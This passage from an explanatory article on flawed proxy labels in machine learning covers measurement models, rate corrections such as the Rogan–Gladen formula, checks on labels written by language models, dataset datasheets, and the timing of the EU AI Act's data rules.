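The X-ray could contain clues to a patient's race, however, and the network might have learned to predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees. The researchers found that it predicted pain better than the grades did even within racial groups. They also trained a version without any Black patients, which could not have learned to associate being Black with pain. That version still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of X-rays accounted for 4.9 times as much on average, so the diversity of the training data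 mattered as well as the label.

The choice of label could affect who gets a knee replacement. If surgeons considered patients with both severe pain and severe damage, and measured damage with the network instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11 to 22 percent. The study can't show that these patients would benefit from surgery, and the researchers don't know which features of the knee the network used. The network's predictions are also imprecise for individual patients, since they explained 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grades.

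### Recording the context

A better label can't replace facts that a model needs to interpret a case. Sometimes those facts already exist and someone only has to keep them. A website can store a comment with its thread, and the makers of a preference dataset can record which rater made each choice. In Colorado, the caller's account is already in writing, but the risk model doesn't receive it.

Developers can't give a model context that doesn't exist yet when the model is used. For example, a model that helps decide whether a pneumonia patient should go home can't use the patient's later treatment as an input. Treatment records are still useful in training, provided that some asthmatic patients did not receive intensive care. Developers would also need to know why doctors chose intensive care for the others, since those patients were probably more ill to begin with.

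When missing context cannot be recovered, dropping an input may limit the damage, as it did in the experiments on arrests and medical costs. But that choice depends on an assumption about how the input relates to the construct. The next type of repair makes such an assumption an explicit part of the model.

### Modelling the link between label and construct

A *measurement model* treats the construct as an unknown quantity and describes how it produced the records. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, built one from the public version of the hospital data, using eight measures of health. They included chronic conditions, medical costs, blood pressure and the severity of diabetes. In simplified form, the model has two layers:

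health = weighted sum of the inputs + error

measure *j* = λⱼ × health + error *j*

Here λⱼ describes how strongly measure *j* depends on health. Training fits both layers together, and the risk score then predicts health instead of cost. To keep race from affecting the score directly, Boeschoten and colleagues included it when fitting the model but treated everyone as Black when making predictions. They then compared patients with equal scores.

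| Risk score | How many more chronic conditions Black patients had |
|---|---|
| Predicts cost | 0.96 |
| Predicts cost, adjusted for race | 0.58 |
| Predicts health from eight measures | 0.05 |

Adjusting the cost model for race removed less than half of the gap, but modelling health removed nearly all of it.

The count of chronic conditions is not an independent test, because it was also one of the eight measures. The model assumes that the measures' errors are unrelated once true health is known. That is doubtful, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have both fewer diagnoses and lower costs. Boeschoten and colleagues also found that, at the same estimated level of health, medical costs were about 22 percent higher for White patients and the number of chronic conditions also differed by race. A score that closes the racial gap in diagnosed conditions may therefore leave a gap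 in actual health.

If there is only one proxy, developers need to get the missing information from elsewhere. Mikhaeil and colleagues use *hierarchical Bayesian models*, which also have layers but start from a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity. In their model of diabetes, each person has an unobserved severity. People have the disease if their severity is above one threshold, but they are diagnosed only if it is above a higher one, which is higher still for people without health insurance.

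Diagnoses alone can't show how far apart the thresholds are, because few diagnoses among the uninsured could mean either little diabetes or little testing. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore set the thresholds using the outside estimates of how many insured and uninsured diabetics are undiagnosed.

The national health survey also measured people's blood sugar, so the result could be checked. Two ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated how many people had diabetes. The one that included insurance status was especially inaccurate for uninsured people, so leaving insurance status out helped. The measurement model did better than both, and its predictions were close to those of a model trained on the true outcomes.

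Someone still had to compare diagnoses with blood tests to produce the outside estimates. A measurement model lets a developer reuse such a comparison instead of testing every patient, but the estimates may not fit the new patients. In a simulated example about policing, Mikhaeil and colleagues deliberately gave their model wrong values. Its predictions became less accurate, and a wrong assumption about how policing was related to offending brought back systematic errors between neighbourhoods. They think the knowledge needed to choose the right values for real crime may not exist.

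These models may also need data on who belongs to a protected group, because record quality differs between groups. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that using this data can conflict with laws against treating people differently by race.

### Correcting a rate

A simpler correction is available when the aim is to estimate how common something is. Let *p* be the true rate, *s* the chance that a true case is on record and *f* the chance that a false one is. As before,

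observed rate = f + (s − f)p

Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *s* − *f* gives the *Rogan–Gladen formula*:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

With the clinic's observed rates and the error rates from the validation sample, the formula gives

town: (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 0.20

villages: (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.11 / 0.55 = 0.20

Both places turn out to have the same level of need.

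The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't change anyone's label. Of every 1,000 villagers, 40 are still wrongly recorded as needing care, and 80 need care but have no record of it. The service now knows how many people it is missing, which is enough to plan how many nurses to hire, but it would still have to examine people to find those 80.

The correction requires accurate values of *s* and *f*. If the service used the town's *s* for the villages, it would get 13 percent instead of 20. If it used the correct *s* but took *f* to be 8 percent, it would get 15 percent. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by *s* − *f*. An error of one point in the villages' observed rate becomes 1.8 points in the corrected rate. If *s* and *f* are nearly equal, the records contain almost no information about the true rate, and the corrected rate can be very wrong.

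### Labels written by language models

The same formula applies when a language model writes the labels, and it is especially important for rare events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Suppose 1,000 out of a million views go to such content. A language model that catches 90 percent of them will flag 900. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other views, that adds 999 false alarms. The measured rate is then 0.19 percent, almost twice the true rate of 0.1 percent, although the model labels more than 99.8 percent of views correctly.

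The formula recovers the 0.1 percent if the error rates are known. But if the site estimates *f* at 0.15 percent, the corrected rate falls to about 0.04 percent. Measuring *f* precisely enough is hard, because even a model that makes no mistakes on 1,000 acceptable items could plausibly have an *f* as high as 0.3 percent.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and keeps checking the model's errors. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They estimate the error rates on a random part of the same daily sample, because a convenient set of test items may be easier or harder to label than what people see on the site. Most false alarms are borderline content, so a rise in the uncorrected rate may still mean that users are seeing worse material.

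Dell and Rambachan describe a correction that doesn't require *s* and *f*. Researchers have the model label everything, have people label a random sample, and then calculate

corrected average = model's average over everything + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 12 percent of 100,000 comments as toxic. In a random sample of 500 of them, the model labels 13 percent as toxic and people label 8 percent. The model is therefore about 5 points too high, and the corrected figure is 7 percent. This works even if the model's errors are large and systematic, because the random sample shows their average size. The sample has to come from the population being measured, because the model may make different errors on last year's comments or on another website's.

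A better model makes the estimate more precise. If *n* is the number of human labels, *N* is the total number of items and ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones, the combined data are worth about as much as

nN / (n + (N − n)(1 − ρ²))

human labels. With 500 human labels, 100,000 comments and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to about 1,380. With a correlation of 0.3, it is only about 550, so the model's 100,000 labels add almost nothing. Dell and Rambachan suggest that for yes/no labels and a reasonably accurate model, a couple of hundred high-quality human labels are often enough.

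Without such a check, researchers can get very different answers from the same texts. Dell and Rambachan cite an experiment that repeated annotation tasks from 21 published studies. A few rewordings of the model's instructions were enough to make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant. A human-labeled sample limits this freedom because researchers must test every version of the instructions against the same correct answers.

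Model-written labels can also bias results when researchers use them to explain something else, such as pay. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) cites work showing that classifiers with error rates below 1 percent can still produce substantial bias. Suppose 2 percent of job adverts are for remote work, and a classifier finds all of them but also mislabels 1 percent of the others. It labels about 99 percent of adverts correctly, but about a third of those it labels remote are not. If remote jobs pay £3,000 more on average, a comparison using these labels will show a difference of only about £2,000.

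Christensen and colleagues estimate this bias by simulation. They create artificial datasets with both true and mistaken labels, using error rates from a small outside sample, and measure how far the mistakes move the result. The outside sample doesn't need to include wages, which makes it cheaper to collect. But the method assumes that the classifier's mistakes are essentially unrelated to the other variables in the analysis, so it wouldn't be suitable if, for example, the classifier mislabelled adverts more often in well-paid industries.

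All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If people judge comments without seeing the threads they came from, a correction will only bring the model's average closer to the wrong figure.

### Documenting what the data measure

People who reuse a dataset can't run the right tests if they don't know where its labels came from. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *datasheet*, a set of questions that a dataset's creators answer in writing. The creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what others should not use it for. They also state whether they observed the data directly, got it from the people concerned or inferred it from something else, and whether they checked it. If information is missing from individual examples, they describe what is missing and why.

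A datasheet for the hospital's data could have stated that the label was cost and that nobody had compared it with illness. A buyer would then have had a reason to ask for the comparison, but finding the size of the racial gap would still have required the health records. Ceccon and colleagues note that most well-known documentation formats are descriptive, and they propose adding measurements such as those in their Data Bias Profile.

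In the European Union, some of this documentation will become a legal duty. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set out their assumptions about what their training and test data are supposed to measure and represent. The data must also suit the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. These requirements address the faults in Colorado and at the hospital, since a provider would have to say what a label stands for and consider whether data from one setting fit another.

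Article 10 does not yet apply. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish guidance on how to comply.

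How providers check their data will depend largely on that guidance. The law will require them to look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, but Ceccon and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how. Under a lenient standard, a company could simply state its assumption that spending measures medical need, which would at least let a regulator or a customer challenge it. A stricter standard could require a validation sample, with error rates for each group.

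### Privacy, expense and delay

Comparing errors by group requires knowing who belongs to each group, and many organisations avoid collecting data on race, health or religion because it is sensitive and tightly regulated. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The data could still leak, but a developer can reduce that risk by collecting sensitive details only for the validation sample, since a few hundred records may be enough to estimate the error rates. Recorded context is harder to limit this way, because a model that uses the caller's account or the doctor's notes needs them for everyone.

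The cost of testing and repairing labels varies widely. Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model instead of human reviewers cut the cost of labelling to less than a tenth and the time to about a fifteenth, with people still checking a sample. Medical examinations and household surveys can't be made cheaper this way, but a validation sample costs far less than replacing every label. The health service can learn how much need its clinic misses from 1,000 examinations, whether it serves ten thousand people or a million. To give each person an accurate score, it has to pay for better labels or accept the assumptions of a measurement model.

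Some outcomes take years to appear. Colorado's developers had to wait two years to learn whether the agency had removed a child, and developers who want to predict strokes over the next ten years need records of patients first seen at least ten years ago. Treatments and recording practices may have changed since then. Developers can instead use an earlier sign, such as high blood pressure, and check it against the final outcome in patients first seen long enough ago. This assumes that the relationship between the two has stayed the same. Dell and Rambachan warn that models often become less accurate when researchers apply them to a new place or period, so developers need to repeat the check. For example, if the villages get a bus to the clinic, the clinic may start to record more than 60 percent of villagers' needs, and a correction based on the old figure would then overstate their need.
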